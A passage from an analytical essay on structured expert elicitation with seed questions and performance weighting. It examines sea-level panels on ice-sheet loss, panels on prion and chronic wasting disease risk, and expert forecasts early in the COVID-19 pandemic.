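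The first objection concerns the step from rates to totals. The experts estimated a rate in the year 2100, and the analysts derived the total by 2100 by assuming a path for the rate, a shape for each distribution and correlations between the ice sheets. They assumed the rate would change in a straight line. If it stayed at 0.9 mm a year until 2050 and then climbed steadily to the same value in 2100, the median total would be about 19 cm instead of 29, and the 95th percentile about 50 cm instead of 84. De Vries and van de Wal kept the straight line but varied the shape of the distributions, and found that 95th percentiles between about 70 and 120 cm were consistent with the experts' answers. They point out that the analysts could have checked their totals by asking the panel for the total as well.

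The second objection is about the weights. The experts differed widely on how fast Antarctica might lose ice in the worst case. In the reanalysis, the performance-weighted upper estimates for both Antarctic ice sheets were higher than most of the experts' own, because a few experts with very high estimates had received high weights. De Vries and van de Wal proposed weighting all the experts equally and showing the spread of their answers at each percentile. Their 95th percentile for the total had a median of 53 cm, with the middle half of expert opinion between 38 and 77 cm. The 84 cm in the 2013 paper was above this range.

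### The reply

In their 2016 reply, Bamber and colleagues first corrected De Vries and van de Wal's statement that the weights depended on how the experts rated their own expertise. The questionnaire asked for such ratings, but the analysts did not use them.

The reply's main criticism concerned the proposed alternative. Bamber and colleagues argue that it amounts to averaging the experts' percentiles instead of their densities, and they show why the resulting ranges are too narrow. Suppose two experts have cumulative distributions $F$ and $G$ with densities $f$ and $g$, and $H$ is the distribution, with density $h$, that results from averaging their percentiles. For every probability $r$,

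$$H^{-1}(r)=\tfrac12\left(F^{-1}(r)+G^{-1}(r)\right).$$

Differentiating both sides gives

$$\frac{1}{h}=\frac12\left(\frac1f+\frac1g\right),$$

with each density taken at its own $r$-th percentile. So $h$ is the harmonic mean of $f$ and $g$, which stays close to the smaller of the two. If one density is 0.99 and the other 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.5 and the harmonic mean about 0.02. One expert's doubt about a region can nearly cancel another's confidence in it.

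Bamber and colleagues then tested this kind of percentile averaging on the seed questions of 33 panels. It would fail a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level in 18 panels and at the 0.1% level in nine. Cooke (2016), in *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment*, adds that averaging percentiles gave narrower ranges than equal weighting and had the best combined score in only four of the 33 panels.

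This evidence counts against using the 53 cm as a 95th percentile. De Vries and van de Wal report the median of the experts' values, while the reply tested their average. But a few very high answers make the median lower than the average, so their upper estimate is probably even more prone to be too low. The evidence also depends on a relatively weak assumption about the seeds, that ranges that are too narrow on many different subjects are likely to be too narrow for ice as well. Using the seeds to pick two experts out of nine takes a much stronger assumption.

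However, the test doesn't address the reason for the reanalysis. De Vries and van de Wal wanted readers to see how much the experts disagreed, and the reply gave a score only for a single combined distribution, without the bands around it. Bamber and colleagues say that they would have gone back to the experts if there had been "two schools of thought" whose ranges did not overlap, and that there were none. But ranges can overlap and still imply very different dangers. If one expert gives 0 to 3 mm a year for West Antarctica and another gives 1 to 40 mm, their ranges overlap, but only the second expert is describing a possible collapse.

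In their response, de Vries and van de Wal agreed that experts need validation and said they did not question the classical model's robustness. They complained that only five of the 13 experts had more than a negligible weight, and that the 2013 paper did not discuss this. They also quoted a remark from its supplement that the experts' ratings of their own expertise on the seed questions were "completely uncorrelated" with their weights. The lack of correlation supports scoring experts instead of trusting their self-assessment, but it would also be expected if scores on four seed questions were mostly luck.

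One of the critics' complaints was that they could not reproduce the panel's equally weighted results from the published answers, and they suspected an error in the tables. The results differed because the critics had taken the arithmetic mean of the experts' percentiles, whereas the classical model averages the experts' probability densities.

### Whether the seeds are relevant to collapse

Neither side asked whether the seed questions had anything to do with the collapse of marine ice. The reply's central argument is that scientists can check the experts even when they cannot check the models. On this panel, they had checked the experts on quantities such as a year's snow and melt in Iceland. That check is useful for forecasts of Greenland's surface melt, which Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections*, name as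 a dominant uncertainty for Greenland in this century. For Antarctic ice flow, the dominant uncertainty is how well the ice shelves will hold back the ice behind them, and the Icelandic question does not test the experts on that.

About two thirds of the forecast's 29 cm median came from Greenland, so seeds about snow and melt are arguably relevant to it. The long upper tail, which matters most to people who plan sea defences, came mainly from West Antarctica. An expert on fast-flowing ice could miss the Icelandic value, lose most of their weight and still have the best judgment of the worst case.

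There were too few seeds to test the upper tail, even if all of them had been relevant. On average, one true value in twenty should lie above a good expert's 95th percentile, so four seeds would produce 0.2 such cases. An expert whose upper limits were slightly too low would almost always look the same as one whose limits were right.

Bamber and colleagues compare their weighting of experts to giving more weight to climate models that reproduce past temperatures well, for example in the Arctic. Those models are tested on the same kind of quantity they must predict, so the comparison would be a good argument for seed questions about the flow of Antarctic glaciers.

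The repeat survey gave the analysts a chance to write seed questions. In 2010 they could have asked each expert to predict how fast the glaciers feeding the Amundsen Sea, in West Antarctica, would be flowing in 2012, then scored the answers that year. The scores would have shown which experts understood fast-flowing ice, but only in glaciers that had not yet collapsed.

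## The 2018 ice-sheet panels and their sixteen seed questions

In the second ice-sheet study, the analysts scored the experts on sixteen seed questions. They also asked directly how much ice would have reached the sea by a given date, so they did not have to assume how the yearly rate would change. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) describes two workshops in early 2018, one in Washington and one near London, at which experts answered the same questions. Of the 31 researchers invited, chosen mainly for their recent publications, four could not come and five declined, which left thirteen in Washington and nine near London.

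Each workshop lasted two days. The experts discussed the target questions as a group and then answered alone, which took six to eight hours. At the end of the first day, the analysts computed preliminary results with equal weights and with performance weights, and presented them on the second day. The experts could then revise their answers, but few did.

The targets were changes from the 2000–2010 average in three processes: accumulation (mainly snowfall), runoff of meltwater, and discharge, the flow of ice into the sea. For each process on each of the three ice sheets, the experts gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. They did this for two temperature paths, which level off in 2100 at 2°C and 5°C above the pre-industrial average. That makes 72 combinations, though Bamber and colleagues assume that meltwater runoff from East Antarctica is zero.

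The experts also judged how the processes would vary together in 2100 under 5°C of warming, and the analysts applied these judgments to the other dates and to the cooler path. For 2300 under 5°C, the 95th percentile for all the ice sheets together is 966 cm with this dependence and 823 cm if the ice sheets vary independently. The seed questions could not test these judgments, because the scores cover only ranges for single quantities. Hanea and Nane warn that experts who are good at giving such ranges may be poor judges of dependence. The analysts used the same weights for the ranges and the dependence judgments.

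### What is known about the seeds

The article and its supplement do not print the sixteen seed questions but refer readers to an archive at the University of Bristol. The archive's description, *Supporting data and files for PNAS paper* (2019), mentions background documents and the experts' anonymous answers to the target questions, but not their answers to the seeds. In the article, Bamber and colleagues say only that the seeds came from the experts' field and had values that could be determined.

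In a briefing note before the workshops, Bamber and colleagues told the experts that seeds would preferably concern measurements due in the near future, but could also combine past data or literature in unfamiliar ways. The analysts had performance weights by the end of the first day, which they could not have computed without the true values. The schedule therefore shows that the seeds they scored that day were retrodictions.

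Whether the seed questions were domain or adjacent seeds depends on the target. In a 2022 article, Bamber and colleagues broke the uncertainty down by process. For 2°C of warming in 2100, the two largest sources were runoff from Greenland, with a 95th percentile of 36 cm, and discharge from West Antarctica, with 42 cm. Runoff is easier to test with seeds than discharge. Satellites and models cover several decades of it, but experts can't just recite the answer, because models given identical climate data for 1980–2012 differed threefold in the runoff they calculated. A question about Greenland's melt in a particular summer would be a domain seed for this target.

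The best available seed questions for West Antarctic discharge would be about the recent speed or thinning of its glaciers. They would be much closer to the target than questions about Iceland's snow and melt, but they would still concern ice that had not collapsed. The difference between seeds and targets is greater for 2200 and 2300, because most of the upper-tail risk comes from instabilities that no one has observed.

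### Scores and weights

The analysts left out two of the 22 experts, who had misunderstood the target questions. One, in Washington, misread the baseline values, and the other, in London, had a different idea of the three processes. Of the remaining twenty, eight had a statistical accuracy above 0.01, and the other twelve scored between 0.004 and 0.00000001. The share above 0.01, about 40%, is the same as in comparable studies, according to a commentary in Resources, the magazine of the research institute that hosted the Washington workshop.

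Only certain scores are possible with sixteen seed questions, so readers can work out from most scores how many true values fell outside an expert's 5–95% ranges. The table gives this count for the eight experts, numbered as in the supplement.

| Expert | Seeds outside the 5–95% range | Statistical accuracy | Information on the seeds | Information on all questions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
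| 14 | 4 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 1.41 | 30% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 28% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.15 | 1.28 | 1.82 | 11% |
| 12 | 5 | 0.09 | 1.68 | 1.25 | 9% |
| 27 | 5 | 0.09 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 8% |
| 9 | 5 | 0.09 | 1.41 | 3.32 | 7% |
| 24 | 6 | 0.04 | 1.96 | 2.80 | 4% |
| 6 | 3 or 6 | 0.03 | 1.68 | 2.51 | 3% |

Expert 3 has an unnormalized weight of $0.517\times0.95\approx0.49$, and expert 14 has $0.399\times1.32\approx0.53$. The eight products add up to about 1.73, so these two experts hold 28% and 30% of the total weight. Their unrounded shares add up to 59%.

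Expert 14 has the largest weight despite missing four of the sixteen true values, while a perfectly calibrated expert would miss one or two on average. Expert 3 missed only one but has less weight because their ranges were wider. By Hanea and Nane's standard, the two accuracy scores are equally good, so the order of the top two means little. The line between experts with and without weight is better supported but not sharp, since expert 24 missed six true values and stayed in, while the best of the twelve excluded experts missed seven.

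The usual optimization would have set the cut-off at 0.399 and kept only experts 3 and 14, both apparently from the Washington workshop. Bamber and colleagues chose 0.01 instead, to represent both workshops, but the two London experts who passed have only 12% of the weight.

### Why the pooled expert scored better

The performance-weighted pooled expert had an accuracy of 0.63 on the seed questions, and the equally weighted one 0.13. The counts behind these scores are very similar. The performance-weighted ranges contained fifteen of the sixteen true values, and the equally weighted ranges contained all sixteen. Equal weighting scored lower mainly because eleven of the true values fell on the same side of its medians. An imbalance at least that large would occur about one time in five even if the medians were perfectly calibrated.

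The two pools differed more clearly in information, with the performance-weighted pool scoring 0.76 on the seed questions and the equally weighted pool 0.55. As in most of the cross-validation tests, performance weighting helped mostly by producing narrower ranges that still held nearly all the true values.

The supplement also gives rare evidence on whether experts behave alike on seeds and targets. It lists each expert's information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, on the seeds and on all questions together. Across the twenty experts, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.3, even though the second includes the seeds. This suggests that an expert's caution on the seeds is a weak guide to their caution on the targets. Expert 9 gave fairly wide ranges on the seeds but had the highest information score on all questions. Expert 2, who had the worst accuracy score,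 gave narrow ranges on the seeds but had the lowest information score on all questions.

Experts may reasonably feel surer or less sure about ice sheets than about the subjects of the seeds, so a difference in the width of their ranges is not in itself a fault. But it weakens the case for assuming that ranges that are about right on the seeds will also be about right on the targets. An expert whose ranges are much narrower on the targets is showing confidence that the seeds did not test.

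### The effect on the forecast

The weights lowered the forecast. The table gives the ice sheets' contribution to sea level in 2100 under 5°C of warming, in centimetres. It excludes the baseline loss of 0.76 mm a year, which the analysts added afterwards.

| How the analysts combined the answers | Experts with weight | Mean | 5% | Median | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting, processes independent | 20 | 86 | 12 | 81 | 177 |
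| Optimized performance weighting, processes independent | 2 | 56 | 1 | 51 | 130 |
| Equal weighting of the eight, with dependence | 8 | 63 | −1 | 46 | 179 |
| Performance weighting of the eight, with dependence | 8 | 59 | −1 | 43 | 170 |

Performance weighting alone cut the median by 30 cm and the 95th percentile by 47 cm (first two rows). Adding the baseline to the last row gives the published result, a median of 51 cm and a 95th percentile of 178 cm.

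The means in all four rows can be compared, because dependence changes the spread of a sum but not its mean. Leaving out the twelve low-scoring experts lowered the mean from 86 to 63 cm, and weighting the other eight by their scores lowered it further, to 59 cm. So most of the drop came from leaving out experts rather than from the exact weights given to the rest.

The low-scoring experts had, on average, given higher estimates of ice loss. The earlier trial for 3°C of warming showed the same pattern, with performance weighting nearly halving the mean. Two cases are limited evidence, and there are several possible explanations. Experts who generally give ranges that are too narrow may also tend to overestimate ice loss. Or specialists in fast-flowing glaciers may expect more ice loss and know less about the subjects of the seed questions. Only the first explanation would justify a lower forecast,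 but the scores are consistent with both.

Bamber and colleagues are encouraged that the two separate workshops broadly agreed. With weights optimized within each workshop, the median for 2100 under 5°C was 48 cm in Washington and 42 cm in London, and the 95th percentiles were 157 and 198 cm. But the workshops disagreed about where the ice would come from. In Washington the 95th percentile was 100 cm for Greenland and 68 cm for West Antarctica, and in London it was 53 cm and 106 cm. This disagreement matters for judging the seeds, because knowledge of melting is more important for Greenland and knowledge of ice flow is more important for West Antarctica.

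### Leaving out one seed, or one expert

To check how much the result depended on any single seed question, the analysts removed each seed in turn, recomputed the scores and weights from the other fifteen, and measured how far the pooled distributions moved. Across these runs, the pooled expert's accuracy ranged from 0.29 to 0.66. The distributions moved by 0.10 to 0.38 on the relative-information scale that the model uses to score experts. By comparison, the individual experts' distances from the equally weighted pool ranged from 0.40 to 2.34, with a median of about 1.3.

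Bamber and colleagues call the scores "extremely robust" against the loss of a seed. That is mostly fair, since the shifts were small compared with the disagreement between typical experts. But removing any one of three seeds moved the pooled expert nearly as far as the distance between the equally weighted pool and expert 3, the expert closest to that pool. Removing an expert usually had less effect, except for the two with the largest weights, whose removal moved the result by 0.44 and 0.35.

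This check shows whether a panel's weights depend on one odd question. Like splitting the seeds in half, it cannot detect a bias that all sixteen questions share, such as a focus on snow and melt. To find out whether the weights depend on the subject of the seeds, the analysts would have to ask the experts a second set of questions on a different subject and see whether the same people did well.

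The separate workshops do not fill this gap, because the same analysts asked both groups the same sixteen questions. Bamber and colleagues describe a more demanding check from the European work on nuclear accidents. The authorities in Brussels required two teams to recruit their own experts and run parallel elicitations, and the results converged strongly. Bamber and colleagues write that most studies can't afford this. They also cite Montserrat, where more than seventy repeat elicitations gave consistent results, but consistency over time is not evidence that the seeds were relevant there either.

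### Different readings of "discharge"

During the London workshop, the analysts discovered that experts had interpreted one target quantity in two ways. The questionnaire defined discharge as the flow of ice across the grounding line, where an ice sheet begins to float, and asked for the change that would contribute to sea-level rise. For ice that rests on rock above sea level, the two descriptions are equivalent. But much of West Antarctica's ice rests on rock far below sea level, and some of that ice only takes up space that sea water would otherwise fill.

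Suppose the ice is 1,500 metres thick and its base is 1,000 metres below the sea surface. Sea water is about 12% denser than ice, so if all the ice flowed away, the water filling the space it left would offset roughly 1,120 metres of it. Only the remaining 380 metres, the part above flotation, would raise the sea. An expert who counted all the ice would give a figure about four times too large.

The analysts asked all 22 experts which they had done. Eighteen had counted only the ice that raises sea level, and four had counted all of it. One of these four had a high score on the seed questions and a large weight, so the analysts converted that expert's Antarctic figures using the ratio between the two quantities in an ice-sheet model. They describe no correction for the other three. If the uncorrected answers stayed in the equally weighted pool, its 95th percentile of 177 cm is somewhat too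 high, and part of the apparent effect of the weights comes from removing a misunderstanding.

Seed questions offer little protection against misread target questions. If an expert misreads a seed, the answer misses the true value and the expert's score falls. If many experts misread it in the same way, the analysts will probably notice and can drop it, as they did with the ambiguous question about sulphur dioxide at Kolumbo. When experts misread a target, there is no true value to compare their answers with. The Icelandic seed from the first panel specified the year, the unit and the sign for a gain or a loss, and it referred to a published figure. Discharge in 2200 was also defined, but there was no measurement to show the experts that they meant different things by it. They found out by discussing it in the second of two workshops.

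### How the forecast compares with unscored ones

Bamber and colleagues compared their result with the IPCC's 2013 report, whose authors had assessed the literature and agreed on a "likely" range, meaning the central two thirds of the distribution. For high emissions, the IPCC put the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 at 6 to 35 cm, with a median of 19 cm. The upper end of the panels' likely range, adjusted to the same temperature, was 94 cm.

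The commentary in Resources blames the IPCC's method. It argues that people who have to agree on a text will concentrate on likely outcomes because unlikely ones are harder to agree on, even though the unlikely ones matter most to risk managers. It adds that nobody had tested whether such statements come true as often as they should. A US defence agency adopted a similar scale of verbal probabilities in 1976 and abandoned it a few years later for that reason.

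The point about unlikely outcomes is sound, since the IPCC's range leaves out the worst sixth of possibilities, where the panels' 95th percentile falls. But the panels' higher numbers came from asking individual experts for their whole distributions, which an analyst can do without seed questions. Weighting the experts by their performance on the seeds brought the numbers closer to the IPCC's, since equal weighting of all twenty would have given even higher ones.

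To estimate total sea-level rise, Bamber and colleagues added the expansion of warming sea water, mountain glaciers and water stored on land. Under 5°C of warming, the median for 2100 was 111 cm, with a 90% range from 62 to 238 cm. A 2018 review of published projections for high emissions, which did not use scored experts, found 5th percentiles as low as 40 cm and 95th percentiles as high as 240 cm. The panels' upper limit is close to that of the most pessimistic earlier studies, and their median lies in the middle of the recent ones. In 2022, Bamber and colleagues estimated about a 10% chance of more than two metres by 2100 on the hotter path, and called this comparable with the high-end scenario in the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report of 2021.

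Bamber and colleagues also conclude that experts had become more uncertain since the first panel. For warming of about 3.5°C, the earlier panel gave a median of 29 cm and a 95th percentile of 84 cm for 2010–2100. The new figures, on the same basis but counted from 2000, were 18 and 73 cm for 2°C, and 43 and 170 cm for 5°C. Halfway between these, at 3.5°C, the median is still about 30 cm, but the 95th percentile is around 120 cm. Bamber and colleagues caution that the questions and scenarios differed. The second study also used different seeds, gave weight to eight experts and used the experts' own judgments of dependence. Some of the increase in uncertainty may therefore come from the method.

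Bamber and colleagues also trace some of the higher estimates to new research, including a hypothesis that tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight once the floating ice in front of them has gone. The first continental simulation to include this process put Antarctica's contribution to sea level by 2100 at 105 cm. Robert DeConto, who led that work, was a member of the Washington panel. By 2021 his group had lowered its estimate, with a 95th percentile of about 60 cm, and other researchers disputed whether the process matters today. A panel convened after 2021 might therefore have given a lower upper limit for Antarctica, even with the same experts and weights.

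Greenland's ice loss in 2019, the year after the workshops, is evidence in the other direction. It was more than twice the annual average for 2003 to 2018, mainly because runoff was exceptionally high. One extreme summer doesn't confirm a forecast for 2100, but it suggests that the experts were right to give wide ranges for runoff, which many scientists had considered well understood.

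## Prion diseases and COVID-19: seed questions for new pathogens, 2010 to 2022

Panels on new infectious diseases, like those on ice sheets, work from a short record, but the disease record can grow much faster. A quantity that experts can only estimate this month may be measured by the next. Analysts could therefore write prediction seeds more easily for a new disease than for a dormant volcano, though panels on prion diseases and COVID-19 made little use of them.

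### Two panels on infected blood

Prions are misfolded proteins that make normal copies of the same protein misfold, slowly destroying the brain. Scientists believe people caught variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal prion disease first reported in 1996, by eating meat from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease). Blood transfusions also turned out to transmit it, and there was no validated rapid test for infected blood. Canadian health officials needed estimates of several unmeasured quantities, such as how many people in Britain carried the infection without symptoms.

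*Expert judgement and re-elicitation for prion disease risk uncertainties* (Tyshenko, ElSaadany and colleagues, 2012) describes two panels that met in Ottawa, one with 14 experts in March 2008 and one with 11 in March 2009. Seven people took part in both. Aspinall facilitated both panels and asked each the same 14 seed questions and seven target questions.

Tyshenko and colleagues do not print the seed questions or defend them. They chose the classical model because they considered it the only one with "genuine empirical control" over the experts' scores. This is Cooke's general argument for seed questions, and it does not show that these particular questions tested judgment about prions.

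There are also reasons to doubt the scores. The second panel discarded two of the fourteen seeds after discussing them, so the experts influenced which questions they were scored on. Seven of the eleven had answered the same questions a year earlier, and because the answers were on record, they could have looked them up in the meantime. Michael Tyshenko and Shalu Darshan, who co-wrote the article, were also among the experts. They may have had no part in writing the seeds, but if they did, they could have known the answers, which would make the seeds useless for testing them.

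Performance weighting gave weight to four experts in 2008 and three in 2009. For two of the 2008 targets, only two of those four experts gave answers. The table shows the pooled medians for the four targets whose wording stayed the same.

| Target | Equal, 2008 | Equal, 2009 | Performance, 2008 | Performance, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many times more infected material it takes to infect a person than a cow | 1,453 | 672 | 4,923 | 1,420 |
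| Probability that an undiscovered prion strain, other than BSE, can cause disease in people | 69% | 64% | 83% | 98% |
| People in Britain infected with vCJD | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 4,980 | 1 in 164,000 | 1 in 6,140 |
| Months from infection until a unit of the person's blood can infect someone else | 35 | 43 | 107 | 38 |

The performance-weighted median changed more between the panels than the equally weighted one on all four questions. The largest change was in the estimated share of British people infected, which rose about 27-fold under performance weighting and about threefold under equal weighting. Some change was reasonable, because a month before the second panel British authorities had reported signs of infection in a man with haemophilia who had received blood products. Tyshenko and colleagues think this report influenced the answers. But every expert in the 2009 panel had access to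 it, so it does not explain why the performance-weighted median moved so much more. A likelier reason is that few experts received any weight.

Performance weighting gave narrower ranges for 11 of the 14 pooled answers, and Tyshenko and colleagues conclude that it provides the best available scientific opinion. They could not check this conclusion because they had no measured values for the targets.

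Two of the other targets in 2008 were badly worded. Everyone has two copies of the gene for the prion protein, and at one position each copy codes for either methionine (M) or valine (V). Every British patient who was infected through food and had been genetically tested by then had two M copies (MM). The panel had to rate the susceptibility of MM people relative to MV people from 0 to 100%. If MM people are more susceptible, the answer should exceed 100%, which the scale did not allow. The weighted answer was 36%, so the experts whose answers received weight had probably reversed the comparison.

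The 2009 panel reworded the question to ask how likely MV people were to become infected compared with MM people, and its weighted answer was 71%. Taken literally, this means that MV people are 71% as likely to be infected. Tyshenko and colleagues read it as 71% less likely, but they read the panel's identical 71% for people with two V copies as 29% less likely. The published figures don't show whether the panel thought a V copy gives strong protection or only slight protection. As with the word "discharge" on the ice-sheet panels, the seed questions could not reveal the confusion.

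### Chronic wasting disease

Chronic wasting disease is a prion disease of deer, elk and moose that was first seen in 1967 in a captive deer in Colorado and has since spread through much of North America. There is not enough evidence to say that it can infect people. *Using expert judgments to improve chronic wasting disease risk management in Canada*, by Oraby, Tyshenko and colleagues (2016), describes a panel of 14 international experts who met in May 2011 and answered ten seed questions and 13 target questions about the disease's latency and spread. All ten seeds were retrodictions, because their answers were already in the published literature.

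The experts then divided 100% among possible futures for the disease in Canada under current control measures: near eradication, persistence for decades, or the eventual extinction of the deer family in Canada. The analysts used the weights to average the experts' probabilities for each future. As on Montserrat, these were probabilities of one-off events, a kind of judgment the seed questions had not tested.

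Oraby and colleagues preferred performance weights because most of the equally weighted answers had wide ranges, which they called "somewhat non-informative". Wide ranges are inconvenient for officials who must choose control measures, but they may be right for a poorly understood disease. Whether the narrower, performance-weighted ranges were better depends on how relevant the ten seed questions were.

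The panel also ranked routes of infection, and the analysts checked the experts without using known answers. Twelve of the 14 experts compared nine possible sources, such as saliva, blood and urine, two at a time, for a total of 36 comparisons. An expert who rates saliva above blood and blood above urine should also rate saliva above urine. The analysts tested each expert's answers for this kind of consistency and left out any that failed. The test is weaker than a good seed question because an expert can be consistently wrong, but it is clearly relevant because it uses answers to the target question itself.

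In 2011 the analysts could have used prediction seeds for the questions about spread, such as how many new infected herds the authorities would find in the next year or two. Alberta had required farmers to submit animals for testing since 2002 and Saskatchewan since 2001, and inspectors had found 68 infected herds in Canada by April 2013.

Seeds for the question of human infection are much harder to write, because adjacent seeds need a neighbouring subject with settled answers. The closest precedent is the spread of BSE from cattle to people, but the difficulty of that jump is as uncertain as the target. Published estimates of the dose a person needs range from the same as a cow to 10,000 times as much, and both Ottawa panels had this quantity as a target.

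### Head teachers as experts

English primary schools closed in March 2020 and partly reopened on 1 June. Epidemiologists needed to know how many close contacts children and staff had at school, because contacts drive the spread of the virus, but few surveys had covered young children. Sparks, Aspinall and colleagues (2021), in *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies*, asked senior school staff, who had watched children mix for years. Asking about contacts avoided much of the difficulty of a new pathogen, because children's behaviour at school was already familiar.

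Panels normally meet for one to three days, but this one worked by email after a video briefing that 17 of the participants attended. A professor of education checked the questions for clarity before the analysts sent them out. Sparks and colleagues describe the seeds as questions whose true answers would be known afterwards. There were only seven, about half the number that Hanea and Nane recommend, yet seven of the 34 volunteers did not complete them. The analysts used the answers of the other 27. A panel can therefore lose members over seed questions when busy people must answer quickly and without a facilitator.

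Only three of the 27 teachers (11%) had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, compared with 27% of experts in the Delft collection. The highest possible score on seven seeds is 0.68. The best two teachers each scored 0.18, which corresponds to two true values outside their ranges. The lowest score was 0.000000004, which requires all seven true values to lie beyond the same end of the teacher's ranges. Overconfidence usually produces misses on both sides, so this teacher may have misunderstood the questions. The pooled expert scored 0.53, with six of the seven true values inside its ranges.

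The analysts didn't use a cut-off, so every teacher kept some weight, but the three best had about 62% of the total. As on the 2018 ice-sheet panels, how narrow an expert's ranges were on the seed questions was a poor guide to how narrow they were on the others. Dividing a teacher's unnormalized weight by their accuracy score gives an information score, apparently for the seed questions alone. Across the 27 teachers, its correlation with the listed information score, which seems to cover all the questions, is only about 0.3.

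Sparks and colleagues report the weighted answers without equally weighted ones, so the effect of the weights is unknown. The weighted answers for normal times do agree with independent measurements. For children in the first years of school, the panel gave a median of 11 close contacts a day and a mean of 15. A 2010 survey of 166 children aged five to nine had found a median of 12 and a mean of 14.6. Electronic badges in American schools had recorded means of 26 to 38, but they also register contacts up to three metres apart, while the panel counted only conversations or interactions within one metre that lasted at least five minutes.

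These earlier measurements could have served as domain seeds, because few head teachers would have known them and they concerned almost the same quantity as the targets. No similar measurements existed for the reopened schools, where the panel estimated that contacts had fallen by 53% for the younger children and 62% for the older ones.

### Forecasts that resolved within days

In late May, before answering the main questions, the teachers also forecast how many pupils and staff would return. The table compares their pooled forecasts (5–95% ranges in brackets) with what happened.

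| Forecast | Pooled median | Panel's own schools | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils, 1 June | 34.5% (3–64%) | 40.1% | 34.4% |
| Teachers, 1 June | 50% (16–100%) | 57.6% | 40.0% |
| Support staff, 1 June | 35% (2–80%) | 51.3% | not known |
| Pupils, 15 June | 48% (6–84%) | no data | 45.3% on 2 July |

Sparks and colleagues conclude that the teachers could make good forecasts. The first row is impressive, but it is the best of the four. The forecast for 15 June matched the national figure for 2 July, while actual attendance on 15 June was still close to its 1 June level. Some teachers also based their forecasts on surveys of parents rather than personal judgment, as Sparks and colleagues acknowledge.

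The wide ranges in the table mostly reflect differences between schools. One teacher expected 5% of pupils to return (range 3% to 6%), and another expected 85% (range 80% to 90%). Both may have been right about their own school. The pooled distribution therefore reflects variation between schools more than the panel's uncertainty about the national figure, and it isn't surprising that the national figure fell inside it.

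These forecasts would have worked better as seeds than as a test of the pooled expert. Each teacher had given a range for their own school, and the true value was available on 1 June, so the analysts could have counted how often each teacher's ranges contained the school's actual figures for pupils, teachers and support staff. They could then have added the counts to the scores from the seven seeds. The questions were about the teacher's own school in the same weeks as the targets, but they would still have tested knowledge of parents and staff rather than of children's contacts.

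### Thirteen weekly surveys in the United States

Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich ran a larger series of short-term forecasts without using seed questions. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* describes their thirteen weekly surveys, run between February and May 2020, of people who build or interpret models of infectious disease. In all, 41 experts took part, usually 15 to 22 at a time. McAndrew and Reich pooled the answers with equal weights, published each week's results and sent them to state and federal health agencies. Forty of the 75 questions had measurable outcomes.

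Every survey asked for the number of confirmed cases at the end of the same week. McAndrew and Reich compared each forecast with that of an "unskilled" forecaster, who for most of these questions spread probability evenly between the lowest and highest values that any expert had given. If $p(x)$ is the probability a forecast gave to the true value $x$, and $p_0(x)$ is the probability from the unskilled forecaster, the relative skill is

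$$\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}-1,$$

which is above zero when the forecast did better. The pooled forecast did better in 11 of the 13 weeks. The typical expert did worse than the unskilled forecaster in each of the first five. Most of the early benefit came from pooling.

The pooled 90% ranges contained the true number of cases in all thirteen weeks. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that about one time in four, so the ranges may have been about right or somewhat too wide. The early forecasts were too low, but they improved after McAndrew and Reich began sending the experts weekly feedback on 9 March.

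The experts also forecast the number of American deaths by the end of 2020, in five surveys from mid-March to early May. The pooled median ranged from 150,000 to a little over 250,000. The official count was roughly 350,000, above every median but inside the range in all five surveys. A computer model that the federal government used in late March had predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August. The experts' ranges were wide, from 6,000 deaths at the lowest to 1.7 million at the highest, but they indicated the danger much better than the model's single figure.

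McAndrew and Reich also tried weighting the experts by performance, but this didn't significantly improve the forecasts, because no expert consistently beat the equally weighted pool. The result is some evidence against seed questions, since the scores came from forecasts about the same epidemic, made by the same kind of expert only weeks apart. It doesn't contradict the cross-validation tests outright, because those mostly used the classical model's scores and panels whose members all answered the same seeds. Here participation changed from week to week, and all the experts were modellers, who may have differed less in skill than the members of a mixed panel.

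The remaining question is whether the people who forecast next week's cases well also forecast the year's deaths better. The survey data are public, but McAndrew and Reich gave each person a new random number in every survey to protect the experts' identities. Outsiders therefore cannot score an expert over many weeks and check whether that score predicts how well the expert forecast deaths.

### Finding seeds in a hurry

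In the first weeks of an epidemic, analysts have few settled facts about the pathogen from which to write retrodictions. They can turn to influenza or earlier coronaviruses, whose behaviour is better known, but this assumes that an expert who judges a familiar virus well will also judge a new one well. BSE is a warning, because scientists at the start of the British outbreak thought the risk to people was low, partly because of what they knew about prion diseases in other animals.

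However, an epidemic is a good source of predictions to use as seed questions. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, a study that used scored panels on foodborne disease, treats predictions as the standard kind of seed question. The American surveys included about three questions a week with measurable outcomes. A panel that started in mid-February could have had fifteen scored answers by late March, soon after the first forecast of the year's deaths.

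One drawback of weekly case counts as seeds is that they depend on testing as well as on infection. In seven of the surveys, the experts estimated that laboratories had confirmed only 6% to 16% of American infections. If testing tripled, confirmed cases could rise steeply while the epidemic stayed the same size. An expert who knew how fast laboratories were expanding could then score well without understanding transmission.

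Successive counts are also closely related. An expert who underestimates how fast the epidemic is growing will miss in the same direction week after week, so five misses in a row may all come from one mistake. This violates the classical model's assumption of independence, and so does the fact that these experts learned from the weekly feedback. In a new epidemic, the judgment of quick learners may matter most, and a score from February would underrate them by April.

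Health agencies often revise early figures too, and when there are few seeds, a revision can change the scores a lot. An expert whose ranges contain six of seven true values, with the seventh above its range, can score up to 0.68. If a later correction moves one more value above its range, the score can drop to 0.18. Analysts can reduce this problem by stating in the question which publication, and of what date, will supply the answer.

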